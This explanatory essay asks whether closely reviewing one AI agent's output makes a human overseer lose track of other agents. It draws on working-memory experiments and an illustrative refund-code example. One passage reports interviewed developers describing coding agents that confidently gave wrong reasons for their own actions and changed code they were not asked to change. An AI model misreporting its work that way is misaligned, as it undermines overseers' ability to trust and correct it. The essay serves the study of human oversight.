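# Working-memory limits on people who oversee AI: do scanning and in-depth checking compete?

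## What an overseer must do and hold in mind

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight of AI as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce the risks sufficiently. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing and correcting faults in what an AI system produces or does. Often this is the system's user.

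An overseer of several AI systems has to keep track of everything that is going on and also examine particular outputs closely enough to find what is wrong with them. Both jobs draw on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep available and work on at one moment. So it is plausible, but so far only plausible, that examining one output closely makes an overseer lose track of the rest. An overseer could also lose track by running out of time, and could lose track of a good deal without missing a single fault.

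### Three agents and one review

Software developers have run into this early because many of them now work with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little instruction along the way. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) describes a developer who runs three coding sessions at once, with one agent building a feature, another fixing a bug and a third writing tests. For each agent, the developer has to know its goal, its current step, its last open question and what it can affect, which makes twelve facts in total.

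| | Filter agent | Refund agent | Test agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Let customers filter past orders by date | Stop the shop paying a refund twice when the payment service is slow | Write automatic tests for the refund code |
| Current step | Editing the order page | Finished, with a change ready for review | Waiting for an answer |
| Last open question | Should the page remember the chosen dates? (Answer: yes) | How long to wait before trying a refund again? (Answer: 30 seconds) | Should a second refund on the same order count as an error? (No answer yet) |
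| What it can affect | The order page, and date code that invoices also use | Every refund the shop pays | Which later changes to the refund code pass and which fail |

The developer now opens the refund agent's change. The new code records the order number of every refund it sends and blocks any further refund for that order. Double payments stop, and the existing tests pass. But a customer who returns shoes on Monday and a coat on Friday from the same order is owed two refunds, and the code will block the second.

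Finding that fault takes more than reading the new lines. Wurzel Gonçalves (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched and interviewed ten experienced reviewers over 25 reviews. They built a mental model of the change on top of what they already understood about the whole system, then compared the actual code with the solution they had expected and the one they would have thought ideal. For the refund change, the developer needs at least:

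- how the old code came to pay twice
- what the new code does, in order, when the payment service is slow
- the rule that refunds ought to follow, which is one for each return and not one for each order
- which other parts of the shop use this code
- the loose ends of the review itself, such as "this is safe only if no order ever needs two refunds", which the developer carries along until reaching the place that settles them

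### What the developer can look up

Not all of this has to sit in the developer's head.

| Item | What the developer can look up | What exists only in the head |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The instruction as typed | What the developer meant and did not type |
| Current step | A status line | Whether the agent ought to be further along by now |
| Last open question | The question, and any answer | The reasons behind the answer |
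| What it can affect | The files it has changed | What depends on those files, if nobody wrote it down |
| The review | Old and new code, test results, the agent's trace | The expected solution, unwritten rules about refunds, the loose ends |

Anthropic's *Agent view*, a manual page for the company's coding tool Claude Code, describes a screen that lists each session in one row. The row shows the session's name, current activity and age, and links to any change the agent has submitted for review. If an agent is waiting, the developer can read its exact question. When the developer opens a session, a short recap appears. While an agent works, its status line refreshes at most once every 15 seconds, using text from the agent's own output.

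That last detail matters because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and heard about agents that confidently gave wrong reasons for what they had done. The goal belongs partly in the right-hand column because these developers also found that things that seemed too obvious to type, including security and maintenance requirements, were not obvious to the agent. In the shop, nobody tells the refund agent that people send things back on different days, because everyone there already knows it.

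Reviewing depends more on the right-hand column than tracking does. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) draws on earlier studies of code review to argue that understanding a change requires knowledge that the change itself does not contain. Reviewers mostly supply this knowledge themselves. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites research in which reviewers relied more on their own knowledge of the code than on its recorded history, and said that unfamiliar files took them longer. An agent's trace, the record of its steps, actions and stated reasons, can provide some of the missing knowledge. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) sorts eleven things that reviewers want to know by whether a trace contains a direct answer, signals that the reviewer still has to interpret, or nothing relevant.

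Even when developers can look something up, they still have to remember that it exists and roughly where it is. One of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had been concentrating on the details of one window. On returning to another, the developer "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" (Microsoft's coding assistant) and could not find the instruction, though it was presumably still in the history.

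### Storage, processing, span and chunk

Psychologists distinguish between storing information in working memory and processing it. The developer stores the test agent's question while reading something else, and processes information when working out what the refund code will do if it tries again after 30 seconds and the payment service answers the first request after 40. A close review takes a lot of processing, but it also requires storage to keep track of unresolved questions.

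A person's span is the largest load they can handle at a set accuracy, and researchers measure it separately for storage and processing. In *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory*, Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018) tested storage by having people see or hear a string of consonants and, after a pause, recall it in order. They tested processing by having people judge simple sums, such as 3 + 5 = 8, as right or wrong under time pressure. Both tests began with five items. If someone got at least 80% right over two trials, the next two were harder; otherwise, they were easier. The span was the highest level at which the person still managed 80%. The paper also cites earlier reports that the two spans correlate only weakly, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other.

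An overseer may be able to keep track of the twelve facts in the table even though one leading theory limits the focus of attention to between three and five units, because those units are chunks. A chunk is several pieces of information that a person holds as one because they already know how the pieces go together. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) gives the string AWOLNASAMIA, which is eleven letters to someone who does not know the acronyms and three items (AWOL, NASA, MIA) to someone who does. *What's in a Name?* (Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane, 2016) gives the binary number 0000011110010011, which converts to 1939 in decimal. A reader who knows some history can then store it as the start of the Second World War.

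Those are chunks that people make on purpose. Gobet and colleagues distinguish them from chunks that form without effort as someone gains expertise, as chess players' chunks of positions do. The second kind probably matters more for an overseer. A developer who wrote the shop's payment code may hold "try again after a timeout" as one familiar unit where a newcomer holds five separate steps, and a developer who planned the three tasks together may need far fewer than twelve slots for them. Agent-written code could be harder to chunk. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that their understanding of such code stayed "very surface level" because they had not created it, and a shallow understanding gives a reader less to build chunks from. This link to chunking is an inference from an interview, and nobody in the study counted chunks.

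### Situation awareness, scanning and checking in depth

The wider picture has a name of its own. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) uses the definition that the engineer Mica Endsley gave in 1988, which has three levels. Here they are in the shop:

1. Perceiving. The test agent has stopped and is asking whether a second refund on the same order counts as an error. The refund agent has finished.
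2. Understanding. The test agent's question is about the very rule that the refund agent has just built into its code, so the two tasks are no longer independent.
3. Projecting. If the developer says "yes, an error" without thinking and accepts the refund change, the test agent will write tests that enforce the wrong rule, and from then on any correct repair will fail them.

A status screen mostly helps with the first level. Each row in Anthropic's agent view describes one session, so the developer has to make any connections between rows. The list of twelve facts is also modest. The National Academies suggest that research on people's awareness of AI systems should cover a system's goals, status and projected actions, as well as the soundness of the underlying data, the system's confidence and whether it can do the task at all.

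Scanning is looking briefly across many outputs or agents to keep situation awareness up to date. Ten of the 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues had arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance. They were looking for agents that had finished, needed an answer, had hit an error, or were taking suspiciously long. They most consistently missed the requests for an answer and the errors.

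Checking in depth means examining one output closely enough to find a hidden fault. One developer, describing serious work on a shared system, told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." The developers also felt that they had to re-read everything after each attempt, because an agent told to fix one thing may alter others.

Scanning won't reveal the refund fault, because the refund agent shows a finished task and passing tests, just as it would if the fix were correct. Checking the refund change, in turn, doesn't help with the filter agent. Langer and colleagues report a similar split in software that matches job applicants to vacancies, where overseers have to monitor the system's overall performance and also review individual matches. Discrimination that builds up over thousands of matches may be invisible in any one of them.

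In practice, the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely watched their agents at work. The oversight they talked about most was reviewing the results afterwards. The researchers guess that this was tolerable because the developers handed out small tasks that finished quickly. They warn that quick glances let subtle errors through when tasks are longer and more complicated.

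### Memory, time and missed faults

The claim that checking gets in the way of keeping track can mean three things. Suppose the review of the refund change takes twenty minutes. The developer read the test agent's question just before starting, and in the sixth minute the filter agent stops with an error.

The memory claim is that checking leaves less working memory for keeping track of the situation. The developer knew about the test agent's question, but working through the refund code made them forget it.

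The time claim is that checking leaves less time for scanning. The developer does not know about the filter agent's error because they have not looked, and they would miss it even with unlimited memory.

As a rough rule, forgetting a fact suggests that the overseer is short of memory, while never picking it up suggests that they are short of time. The interviews by Long and colleagues include both cases: one developer forgot what they had told Copilot, and another sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one session. But people also forget things during twenty minutes of easy work, so to show that checking caused the loss, a study would have to compare it with an equally long stretch of easy work. The distinction still matters to anyone setting up the job, because a written note of the test agent's question helps with forgetting but not with missed information, which calls for an alarm,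 a shorter review or another person.

The oversight claim is that this loss makes overseers miss faults they would otherwise catch. In the shop example, a developer who remembers the test agent's question has a reason, on reaching the line that refuses a second refund, to ask whether a second refund is ever right. To a developer who has forgotten the question, the line looks like a sensible way to prevent double payment. But forgetting is often harmless. Whether the order page remembers the chosen dates has no bearing on refunds, and the developer can look it up afterwards. So checking could, for either reason, push much of the situation out of an overseer's memory without causing any more missed faults. Only a count of the faults people find and miss can settle whether it does.

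People who build and study AI agents commonly worry that overseeing them strains working memory. In *Agent view in Claude Code*, which announces a status screen, Anthropic says that running agents in parallel used to take "an overloaded mental ledger", though it has reason to emphasize a problem its product is meant to solve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give a longer argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They say an overseer has to judge each decision as an expert would, guard against unintended outcomes, follow a plan of many steps, and remember the agent's goals, its current state and what it has already done. They argue that all of these tasks burden working memory and that today's interfaces aren't designed to help.

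Mitchell and colleagues argue for this in a position paper but do not measure it. The source they cite for it is the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Interviews can show that people find the work hard, but not that limited working memory is the reason. Mitchell and colleagues also write that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it, which describes a shortage of time rather than of working memory.

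## Estimating how much remembering suffers when people must also think

Psychologists separate a shortage of memory from a shortage of time by first making sure that people have seen everything they need to remember. They show someone a few items, give them something to work out, and then ask them to recall the items. The dual-task cost is how much worse a person does on one task when they do a second task with it. Many of these studies use a complex span task, in which a person alternates between seeing a letter and judging whether some digits are odd or even, then recalls all the letters in order. The letters represent the developer's twelve facts about three agents, and judging the digits represents reviewing the refund change.

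Theorists disagree about why remembering suffers when people must also think, and some have expected it to suffer hardly at all. This matters when designing an overseer's job because the theories suggest different remedies, such as more efficient reviewers, more pauses, or better knowledge of the system.

### One space or several stores

The simplest explanation, proposed by Case, Kurland and Goldberg in 1982, is that a person has one fixed mental space and divides it between operating on information and storing it. Reviewing the refund therefore leaves less space for remembering the three agents. A person can store more by operating more efficiently, because efficient operations need less space. In support, Case and colleagues reported that older children's advantage in memory span disappeared once both age groups processed information equally efficiently.

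Barrouillet and Camos (2012), in *As Time Goes By*, describe a later experiment with a different result. Children aged 8 and 11 remembered letters while adding 1 to three digits after every letter, and the older children remembered many more. The experimenters then had the older children add 2, which took them about as long as adding 1 took the younger ones. The gap shrank, but it closed only when the younger children also got longer breaks after each sum. So the children seem to do something during the breaks that helps them remember, which a simple division of space between remembering and thinking doesn't account for.

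Baddeley and Hitch had already argued in 1974 that storing and processing information rely on separate components. As Doherty and colleagues recount, remembering three items had no effect on how well people reasoned or understood language, and remembering six slowed them down without making them less accurate. If storage and processing shared a single resource, six items should have done more harm. In Baddeley and Hitch's account, one component, the phonological loop, holds a short string of words by their sound, and people maintain the string by repeating it silently. Another, the central executive, does the thinking. On this view, the developer could keep silently repeating "test agent waiting, filter agent editing" while reasoning about the refund code.

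Robert Logie's version replaces the central executive with a set of more specialized functions and makes a sharper prediction, that storing and processing should barely affect each other as long as each component stays within its own limit. When a list exceeds the capacity of its store, people use other resources to help remember it, and their processing suffers. *Resource-sharing in multiple-component working memory* (Doherty and Logie, 2016) reported two experiments that fit this prediction. People remembered digits while also judging whether boxes appeared in the top or bottom half of a screen. A longer list made these judgements less accurate only if it exceeded that person's own span, and harder judgements did not impair memory. Doherty and Logie suspected that rival teams had found a general trade-off because they gave everyone the same load, which overloaded some people.

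*The value of a simple theory of working memory* (Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott, 2024) describes Nelson Cowan's model, in which working memory consists of whatever is currently most active in long-term memory. Within it, a focus of attention holds three to five chunks, and a person can quickly swap in related ideas from outside the focus. When someone has to remember and think at once, the items to be remembered must share those few places with the task's goals, steps and data.

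Morey and colleagues draw a practical conclusion that applies to dashboards. If the limit applies to words and pictures together, showing half of the information as text and half as graphics doesn't give the viewer a separate capacity for each. To hold more, the viewer has to know more, so that each chunk connects to more ideas. Cowan's model is less helpful for estimating how much thinking impairs memory, because it specifies how much the focus of attention can store but not how much of that capacity a given piece of thinking uses. Pougeon, Camos and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Quantifying resource sharing in working memory*, and add that Baddeley and Hitch's own latest version of their model, published in 2021, does predict some interference between storing and processing.

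### Load as a share of time

In the most exact account, Barrouillet and Camos assume that attention can handle only one demanding operation at a time. While it is occupied with a digit or a line of code, memories of everything else fade. Between operations, attention can return to those memories and restore them, which they call refreshing. How much people forget therefore depends on the share of time that processing occupies their attention, so an easy task at a relentless pace can impair memory more than a hard one with pauses.

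Cognitive load is that share. Langerock, Oberauer and colleagues, in *The cognitive load effect in working memory*, write it as:

**cognitive load = a × N ÷ T**

Here *a* is how long each operation occupies attention, *N* is the number of operations and *T* is the total time available. Suppose someone has to make six judgements in the six seconds between letters, and each judgement takes 0.6 seconds of attention. Processing occupies 3.6 of the six seconds, so the load is 0.6, and 2.4 seconds remain for refreshing. With four judgements, processing occupies 2.4 seconds and the load is 0.4. Spreading the six judgements over nine seconds would also reduce the load to 0.4.

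In an early test of this idea, Barrouillet, Bernardin and Camos had people read 4, 8 or 12 digits between letters to be remembered, in 6, 8 or 10 seconds. The nine combinations ranged from 0.4 to 2 digits per second. As this rate rose, the number of letters people could recall fell in a straight line.

Later experiments varied the parts of the formula separately. In one, people had to remember letters while checking multiplications written either in digits (4 × 3 = 15?) or in words (four × three = fifteen?). The words took about 0.4 seconds longer to process, while the free time after each answer stayed at 0.8 seconds. People remembered fewer letters with the words. They also remembered fewer positions in space, so confusion between the words and the letters can't be the whole explanation. Other experiments confirmed the prediction that adding more operations at the same pace doesn't affect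 recall.

The fitted line comes from a 2011 paper by Barrouillet, Portrat and Camos, *On the law relating processing to storage in working memory*, which derives a mathematical function from the time-based model. They used four kinds of processing: retrieving something from memory, choosing a response, updating a value and holding back a habitual response. They estimated the load of each by dividing the time people spent processing by the time allowed. Average span fell in a straight line as load rose, whatever the kind of processing.

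An idealized version of such a line is easy to work with. If people lost everything whenever processing took up all their attention, then:

**span under load = span without load × (1 − cognitive load)**

Someone who can hold five letters with nothing else to do would hold three at a load of 0.4 and two at a load of 0.6. People usually do better because they can also repeat letters silently. In the time-based model, the phonological loop holds about four letters using little attention, so only further letters depend on refreshing.

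If this carries over to code review, the length of a review matters less than the share of that time the code occupies the developer's attention. A developer who reads the refund change for two minutes without a break could forget more about the other agents than one who takes twenty minutes but stops after each function to think about them. However, *a* is hard to measure in code review. An experimenter can time how long someone takes to judge a digit, but a developer looking at a line of code may be thinking about the code, the test agent or something unrelated.

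### What people do in the pauses

Klaus Oberauer and colleagues accept that pauses help but reject the explanation that memories fade and people use the pauses to refresh them. In their interference model, the processing task leaves its own material in working memory, where it gets mixed up with the items to remember, and people use free time to clear that material out. If so, the time limits and order numbers from the refund code would interfere with the developer's memory of similar details about the other two agents, and a pause would help by letting the developer drop what they no longer need.

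Langerock and colleagues, including Oberauer, found a result that is hard to reconcile with either explanation. In their first experiment, students remembered six letters and sorted tones into high and low. The tones came every two seconds or, to double the load, every second. Either six seconds of tones followed each letter, or 12 seconds of tones followed the whole list. The faster pace hurt memory when the tones came between the letters, but not when they came after all of them. Across three experiments, the only exception was a processing phase of more than 30 seconds after the letters, and even then the effect was smaller.

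In the third experiment, having a processing task at all hurt memory in both arrangements, so people can't safely think about something else even after they have learned the list. But once they had learned it, the task's pace mostly stopped mattering. The time-based and interference models both predict that pace should matter in both arrangements, since people would still have memories to refresh or distracting material to remove.

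A developer who keeps receiving updates between parts of the review is closer to the first arrangement. The second is more like looking over all three agents and then reviewing the refund change. The formula therefore has better support when updates keep arriving during the review. Still, a twenty-minute review is far longer than any of these tasks, and the one exception came with the longest one.

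Langerock and colleagues discuss several other things that might happen during the pauses, none of which explains all the results. One possibility is that taking in new information uses up a resource, which then needs time to recover. In a 2021 study by Mızrak and Oberauer, a pause improved memory only for the items that came after it, whereas refreshing should have helped the earlier ones. If recovery is the explanation, a break in the review mostly helps the developer take in the next status report.

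People do remember something better when they deliberately think back to it. In *Refreshing boosts memory but does not protect it against interference*, Hautekiet, Vergauwe and Souza (2026) showed people six coloured disks for one second. Using arrows as cues, people then thought back to some disks once, some twice and others not at all. On half the trials, they next had to judge a spoken digit as odd or even (first experiment, 78 people analysed) or a colour as warm or cold (second experiment, 62 people analysed). In both experiments, people remembered a colour more precisely the more often they had thought back to it, and less precisely after an interruption. But the interruption reduced precision just as much for colours they had thought back to as for those they had not. By analogy, running through the three agents before starting a review should help the developer remember them, but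 the review should still harm that memory just as much.

### Three rival teams run the same experiments

Because there were so many theories and slightly different tasks, each team could keep finding evidence for its own view. Doherty and colleagues tried to avoid this by putting supporters of three theories on one team: Logie for separate components, Cowan for the focus of attention, and Barrouillet and Camos for time-based sharing. They agreed on the tasks and registered their predictions in advance. They also set every load at each participant's own span, which addressed the complaint that earlier studies had simply overloaded people.

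In each of the four experiments, people were given a string of letters, waited ten seconds and recalled it. During the wait, they either did nothing or checked sums at their own maximum speed. In the first two experiments, they did this both in silence and while repeating "ba" twice a second, which interferes with silent rehearsal. In the last two, they repeated the syllable throughout, including while the researchers measured their spans. This lowered the average storage span from around six and a half letters to about five.

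The table shows how much worse people remembered when they also had to do sums. The unit is the typical difference between one person and another. The team counted 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Experiment | Separate components | Time-based sharing | Focus of attention | Measured cost to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Letters on screen, 64 people | Small | Medium | Large | 0.73 |
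| 2. Spoken letters, 64 people | None | Medium | Medium | 1.21 |
| 3. Letters on screen, syllables throughout, 32 people | None or small | Medium | Larger than in 1 and 2 | 1.64 |
| 4. Spoken letters, syllables throughout, 32 people | None or small | At least as large as in 3 | Larger than in 2 | 1.32 |

No theory predicted the full pattern of results. Logie's side was wrong about memory but did better on processing. Having to remember the letters made no detectable difference to performance on the sums in experiments 1 and 3, and lowered it by only about 0.4 in experiments 2 and 4. Barrouillet and Camos had expected processing to suffer in every experiment. Cowan's side had expected it to suffer in the first two, changed its prediction to no effect after seeing those results, and was then wrong about the fourth.

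The memory loss also looks smaller in percentage points. Adding the sums lowered the share of letters people recalled by around 10 points in the first experiment and around 15 in the second. Both drops are large compared with the differences between people, but people still remembered most of what they had remembered without the sums. Doherty and colleagues attribute part of the long disagreement to one camp looking at what people lose and another at what they keep.

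Barrouillet and Camos suggest that memory suffered much more than the sums because people put the sums first, as each one appeared on the screen and needed an answer right away. Cowan's team suggests that once someone starts retrieving an arithmetic fact, they can't share that attention with anything else until they have it. Both teams proposed these explanations after seeing the result, which neither had predicted. If the first is right, scanning may suffer, since the code under review is in front of the developer and agents waiting for an answer may sit idle.

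The team's own data also supported the earlier reports that storage and processing spans correlate only weakly. Across the four experiments, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.24, and none was statistically significant.

### How much people keep

Doherty and colleagues showed that remembering suffers when people must also think, but not how much of a shared resource the two tasks use. Pougeon and colleagues tried to measure this. They first found the most letters each person could recall and the most digits that person could judge as odd or even in six seconds, both with at least 90% accuracy. Then they combined the two tasks at those levels in a complex span task, with six seconds of digits after every letter, and expressed each result as a percentage of that person's span.

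The sum of the two percentages shows how much storing and processing compete. If they were independent, a person could reach full span on both at once, for a total of 200%. If they shared one resource completely, a person might keep 50% of each, or 70% of one and 30% of the other, but the total would stay at 100%. It could also fall below 100%, because switching between the two may take time and effort.

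The first experiment had 24 students. The second had 48 different students, who also repeated "ba bi bou" at one syllable a second to keep them from silently rehearsing the letters.

| | 24 people, free to rehearse | 48 people, repeating syllables |
|---|---|---|
| Storage span | 6.42 letters | 3.77 letters |
| Processing span | 5.88 digits in six seconds | 5.73 digits in six seconds |
| Letters recalled, alone and combined | 5.62, then 4.17 | 3.33, then 1.73 |
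| Digits judged correctly, alone and combined | 4.87, then 3.39 | 4.84, then 3.48 |
| Storage span kept | 66% | 45% |
| Processing span kept | 58% | 61% |
| Total | 124% | about 107% |

Both totals are much closer to a complete trade-off than to independence. But 200% is a harsh standard for independence, because people didn't quite repeat their best performance even when they did one task at a time. They reached 88% of their storage span and 83% or 84% of their processing span, which adds up to about 171%. Compared with what they managed on each task alone, people who could rehearse kept about three-quarters of their letters, and people who couldn't kept about half. In both experiments, people kept roughly seven-tenths of their digits.

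Blocking silent speech therefore hurt memory a good deal but barely changed processing. That fits the idea that silent rehearsal takes little attention, and that people who can't rehearse must rely on a resource that the digit task also uses. But the result fits several theories, since Barrouillet and Camos, as well as Cowan, all allow for some form of rehearsal.

The 107% is harder for a strict sharing theory to explain, because switching should have pushed the figure below 100%. Perhaps the two jobs only partly rely on the same resources, as Logie thinks. Or the percentages may not rise in proportion to attention. If the first half of someone's attention gets them 55% of their best score and the second half only 45%, then an even split gives a total of 110%, even though the jobs share all their resources. Pougeon and colleagues know of little evidence for such a curve. They prefer a related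 possibility, that extra attention stops improving memory beyond some point, and they mention recent results of their own that fit it.

Here, people's performance dropped a lot on both jobs, unlike in the adversarial experiments. The tasks differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why. One clue is that the first group in Pougeon and colleagues' study reported giving priority to the letters, which suggests that people have some choice over which job suffers.

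Pougeon, Belletier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory*, removed that choice by telling 20 students to prioritize judging the digits. They counted only the trials on which a student judged digits at least as well as when doing nothing else. The students, whose average span was 6.85 letters, recalled 5.84 letters when they had no digits to judge and 1.05 when they prioritized digits shown at full pace.

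Another condition tested whether that last letter came from working memory or long-term memory. The students counted backwards by threes for a minute before recalling the letters, which should have cleared working memory. They still recalled 0.48 letters on average. A second group of 20 repeated syllables during the main task and recalled 0.95 letters immediately and 0.62 after the minute of counting. So it seems that half or more of what survived came from long-term memory, and that intense processing had emptied working memory almost completely in well under a minute.

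People remember more if they see the whole list before the processing task starts. Langerock and colleagues describe a related study by Barrouillet's team in which people again gave the processing task absolute priority. They remembered 0.56 letters when the processing came between letters and 1.80 when it came after the last one. The researchers suggest that people who see the letters in a row can group them and store the groups in long-term memory. That is one reason for a developer to look over all the agents together before starting a review, although people still remembered very few letters this way.

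### Relations between facts, and the effect of practice

A developer reviewing code has to remember separate facts and also work out how they relate to each other. The second task has a different limit, which Halford put at about four interacting variables in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). People in that study interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a discount may sell more coats in winter but not in summer. If that holds only for new customers, the interaction involves three variables. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

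Whether the shop should send a refund could easily depend on four things: whether it has already paid for this return, whether the payment service answered the first request, how long ago that was, and whether the customer has since cancelled the return. A developer can usually split such a problem up, for instance by dealing first with returns the shop has already paid for. The graphs were designed to be hard to split up in this way, so people had to consider all the variables together. The limit should therefore matter mainly for the parts of a review that the developer can't take one at a time. It is close to Cowan's three to five chunks, which may mean the two are connected, but Cowan's limit is on how many things people can keep available, not on how many they can relate to each other.

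Practice can greatly reduce how much people slow down when they do two things at once, at least for a narrow pair of tasks. In *Simultaneous cognitive operations in working memory after dual-task practice*, six students kept two items in mind and updated one with numerical operations and the other with spatial ones. At first, most of them took much longer when doing both operations at once. After 24 sessions, doing both at once took no longer than doing the slower one alone.

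In a second experiment, practising each task separately didn't reduce the performance loss from combining them. The students had to practise the two together, so their improvement can't have come simply from getting faster at each one. If this applies to overseers, someone who has spent years reviewing code and coordinating projects separately may still be a beginner at doing both at once. But results from six people who practised the same two small tasks for 24 sessions are weak evidence about work in which every change is different. Updating two items is also much less demanding than keeping track of three agents.

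### Twelve facts about three agents

Suppose the developer can remember exactly twelve facts about the agents, and that the percentages for letters also apply to these facts. No measurements support either assumption, so the numbers only illustrate how much the conditions matter.

| What the developer is doing | Share of span kept in the letter experiments | Facts left out of twelve |
|---|---|---|
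| Remembering the facts, with no review | 88% | 10 or 11 |
| Reviewing at full stretch, free to rehearse the facts | 66% | About 8 |
| Reviewing at full stretch, unable to rehearse | 45% | About 5 |
| Reviewing at full stretch and putting the review first | About 16% | About 2 |

The developer would forget one or two facts even without the review, so with rehearsal the review itself accounts for a loss of two or three. If anything, the third row understates the loss, because people who couldn't rehearse had a lower span to begin with. If the developer could remember twelve facts with rehearsal, only about three would be left after a review without it.

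Nor do these experiments show whether the developer would lose harmless facts or the one that gives away the refund fault.

An overseer may not lose this much. Experimenters choose letters because they mean so little, and Doherty and colleagues left out the vowels partly to stop people from pronouncing the strings, which would have made them easier to remember. The developer's facts are related to each other and to years of knowledge about the shop. Morey and colleagues give the example of a conversation in which somebody secretly swaps one stranger for another. About half of people don't notice, but nobody would miss the swap if the first person was a close friend. A developer who knows the three tasks well may be like someone talking to a close friend.

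Laboratory scoring is also stricter, because a letter recalled in the wrong place counts as an error. When Pougeon and colleagues rescored their 2026 results without regard to order, recall under a full processing load rose from 16.5% to 23.4%, and from 26.3% to 39.1% among those repeating syllables. The developer doesn't need to remember the agents in order, though mixing up which one is waiting for an answer would be a real mistake. The developer can also stop halfway through a function to look at the other agents, whereas laboratory participants don't control the pace.

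The relation between the two jobs also differs. Whether 7 is odd has nothing to do with the letter K, but the refund review is about one of the three agents and bears directly on another agent's question. Reviewing the code could remind the developer of the facts they need to remember, or it could make those facts harder to recall if interference between similar material causes forgetting.

Other differences point to larger losses. A question like "should a second refund on the same order count as an error?" is longer than a letter and harder to repeat silently, so the developer may be more like the people who had to say "ba bi bou". Overseers also need working memory for more than a list. In *How the Working Memory with Distributed Executive Control Model Accounts for Task Switching*, Vandierendonck (2021) argues that people use it to hold their current goal, their chosen means of reaching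 it, the constraints of the situation and their interim results. The model has a separate store for this information, so the number of letters someone can recall may be a poor guide to whether they will remember what they were checking for.

Nearly all of these participants were students in their late teens or twenties. In *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing*, Forsberg, Belletier and colleagues (2025) found that the drop in performance from doing two tasks at once levels off in mid-life, and that some measures of working memory decline faster with age than others. A single correction for age would therefore not be enough to convert the students' percentages into figures for older developers.

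Finally, a complex span task gives people an uninterrupted second to take in each letter, whereas an agent can report an error while the developer is making a decision. *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding*, published in 2026, found that choosing a response to something on a screen made people worse at getting spoken words into memory. The choice probably delays storage of the words, so some are lost before it can start. This complicates the rule of thumb that forgetting a fact suggests a shortage of memory and never picking it up suggests a shortage of time. A developer who hears an alert while deciding whether to accept a line of code may have had time to notice it but still not have stored it in memory.

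## What Sudoku and Minesweeper studies show, and how oversight differs

A puzzle is closer to the developer's job than the letter experiments were, because players use the facts they have already found to work out the next one. Leu, Tang and Abbass (2018), in *On the role of working memory in trading-off skills and situation awareness*, used a computer simulation of Sudoku to study whether the way of looking for information or the room to remember it matters more when memory is limited. Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, studied people playing Minesweeper.

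### Nineteen simulated Sudoku players

A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine three-by-three boxes, and each of these must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Leu and colleagues simulated 19 players, each with 54 units of working memory. Each player's memory had a fixed split between scanning skills and what scanning had found, which the researchers call situation awareness. The first player had 9 units for findings and 45 for skills, the next had 11 and 43, and so on up to 45 and 9.

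Each of the ten skills was a pattern for looking at part of the grid. Players could scan 3, 5, 7 or 9 cells of a row or of a column, or 5 or 9 cells of a box. A skill took up one unit per cell, so all ten would have needed 62 units, more than any player had.

| Player | Units for findings | Units for skills | Most skills that could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest store | 9 | 45 | 8 |
| Even split | 27 | 27 | 5 |
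| Largest store | 45 | 9 | 2 |

Each player gave every skill a weight between 0 and 1, random at first, and loaded the highest-weighted skills that fit. It then visited each empty cell, scanned the grid with those skills and added what it found to a store. Once the store was full, each new finding replaced the oldest. The player also used the rules of Sudoku to narrow down which digits could go where.

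After a fixed number of steps, the program counted the digits that were still possible in each player's empty cells and compared the total with that of the worst player:

**score = 1 − (player's remaining possibilities ÷ worst player's remaining possibilities)**

A player with 30 possibilities left, when the worst player had 120, would score 0.75.

Players then learned by copying the skill weights of better players with similar memories. To choose whom to copy, a player multiplied each other player's score by the similarity of their splits, which ranged from 0 for the two extremes to 1 for identical splits. For a player with 27 units for findings, another with 45 units has a similarity of 0.5, so its score of 0.9 counts as 0.45. One with 31 units and a score of 0.8 counts as 0.71, so it is the better one to copy. If 0.71 is higher than the first player's own score, the first player's new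 weights are 71% the other player's and 29% its own.

The players repeated each puzzle until at least one of them completed it or copying stopped helping, then moved on to a harder one. The first of the nine puzzles had 5 empty cells and the last had 49. The researchers ran the experiment ten times with different random starting weights.

Everyone completed the easiest puzzles. From about the fifth puzzle, which had 19 empty cells, scores dropped sharply for players with large stores and few skills. Players with small stores and many skills coped better. The most effective single skill was scanning a full column, and players with large stores used it most. They still fell behind, presumably because they had little room for other skills to combine with it.

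This suggests that losing track of the situation is not the main danger, probably because a player who forgets a digit can find it again on the grid, while a player without the right way of looking may never find it.

The two halves of the simulated memory don't match an overseer's two jobs, so the simulation doesn't show that checking matters more than scanning. In the simulation, scanning counts as processing, and the other half of memory holds the results of scanning. The closest thing to in-depth checking is deducing a digit from the rules, which takes up no simulated memory. A fairer comparison would be between a developer who knows where to look up each agent's status and one who can remember it.

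### What the simulation assumes

Leu and colleagues ran a simulation with no human participants. They assumed the trade-off, following Case's idea of one fixed mental space, by making the two parts of memory always add up to 54 units. Their simulation can suggest which use of memory would matter more if the two competed unit for unit, but it can't show whether they do in people.

The number of units each skill takes up is also an assumption. Scanning a column takes up nine units for a simulated player, but someone familiar with Sudoku can hold "check the column" as one chunk. If every skill took up one unit, the player with the largest store could load nine of the ten skills and would probably lose most of its disadvantage.

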